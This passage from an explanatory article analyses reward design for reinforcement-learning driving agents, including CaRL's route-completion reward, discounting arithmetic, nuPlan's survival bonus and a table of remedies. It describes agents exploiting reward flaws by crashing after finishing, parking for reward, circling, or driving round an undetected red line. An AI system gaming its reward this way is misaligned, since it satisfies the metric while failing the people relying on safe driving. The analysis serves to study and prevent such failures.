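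The larger benefit is that big batches let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues raised the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples and the batch size to 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The score started at 31 because they had given the car a wider view, which makes the task harder to learn. Training took a week on eight graphics processors. On the same benchmark, Roach scored 22 with its original settings, the best imitation-learning planner scored 62, and a rule-based planner that has advance information about which hazards will appear scored 73.

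The agent that beat Roach by 42 points had a new reward, but it also had 30 times the data, different inputs and better training settings. The paper reports no run with Roach's reward at 300 million samples. The experiment is good evidence that the composite reward fails with larger batches under these settings, but it can't show how much of the final score comes from the reward.

### What CaRL's reward leaves open

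Nothing in the reward favours a quick drive over a slow one. Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting for urgency, but discounting also reduces the loss from a crash. At the finished agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a car on a 1-kilometre route earns about 0.046 points per step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted future rewards total at most 4.6 points. A crash loses about 5.6 points, and a second's delay loses 0.44. Based on these losses alone, the car should accept a collision risk of up to 8 per cent to save a second.

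The near-miss factor is a stronger deterrent. It halves the reward for the next 50 seconds, so the car loses about 2.3 points even if it hits nothing. That is five times what the car gains by saving a second.

Without discounting, this factor would let a car that has just had a near miss stand still for 50 seconds, below the 90-second limit, and then finish the route at full reward. At γ = 0.99, waiting that long would remove over 99 per cent of the value, so the agent should drive on.

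A fixed episode length causes another problem. In nuPlan, every scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner, and a car that has finished can lose only P. Jaeger and colleagues found that their planners drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions, so they reduced the original reward to 40 per cent and added a survival bonus of 0.4 per step, which totals 60 points over the 150 steps.

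| Drive in nuPlan | Route completion only | With survival bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the route safely | 100 | 100 |
| Complete it in half the time, then crash | 99 | 69.6 |
| Crash halfway, after half the time | 49 | 49.6 |
| Stand still | 0 | 60 |

With the bonus, a car loses a lot of reward if it crashes after the finish. Standing still also now earns more than crashing halfway, so this version passes Knox and colleagues' test, which the original fails. The drawback is that a parked car now gets 60 per cent of the maximum. This is less risky in nuPlan, where cars start at speed, than it would be in CARLA.

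In CARLA, the trained agent still often missed motorway exits, and cars running red lights often hit it from behind. Jaeger and colleagues warn that learning methods which rely more on one-step value estimates than PPO does may struggle with a reward that gives so little guidance, but they didn't test any. The design also works only if the program detects violations, so a car that drives round the end of a red line, as in Tartu, would keep its route reward under CaRL too.

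### The remedies compared

| Change | Failure it prevents | Failure it can cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger collision penalty | Early crash | Parking or timid driving | One run in *BXRL*; weight changes in the skid-recovery study |
| Non-negative reward | Early crash | Parking or stopping short | Arithmetic and a brief remark in *Reward Redesign* |
| Idle penalty | Parking | Creeping, circling, running red lights | Argument only |
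| Capped speed reward | Reckless speed | Driving too slowly for the traffic | Argument only |
| Signed progress | Circling and shuttling | Reluctance to reverse | Proof, if the gains and losses cancel over every loop |
| Route completion with multiplied factors | Circling, waiting for reward | Tolerance of crashes, slow learning with small batches | Controlled comparison by Jaeger and colleagues |
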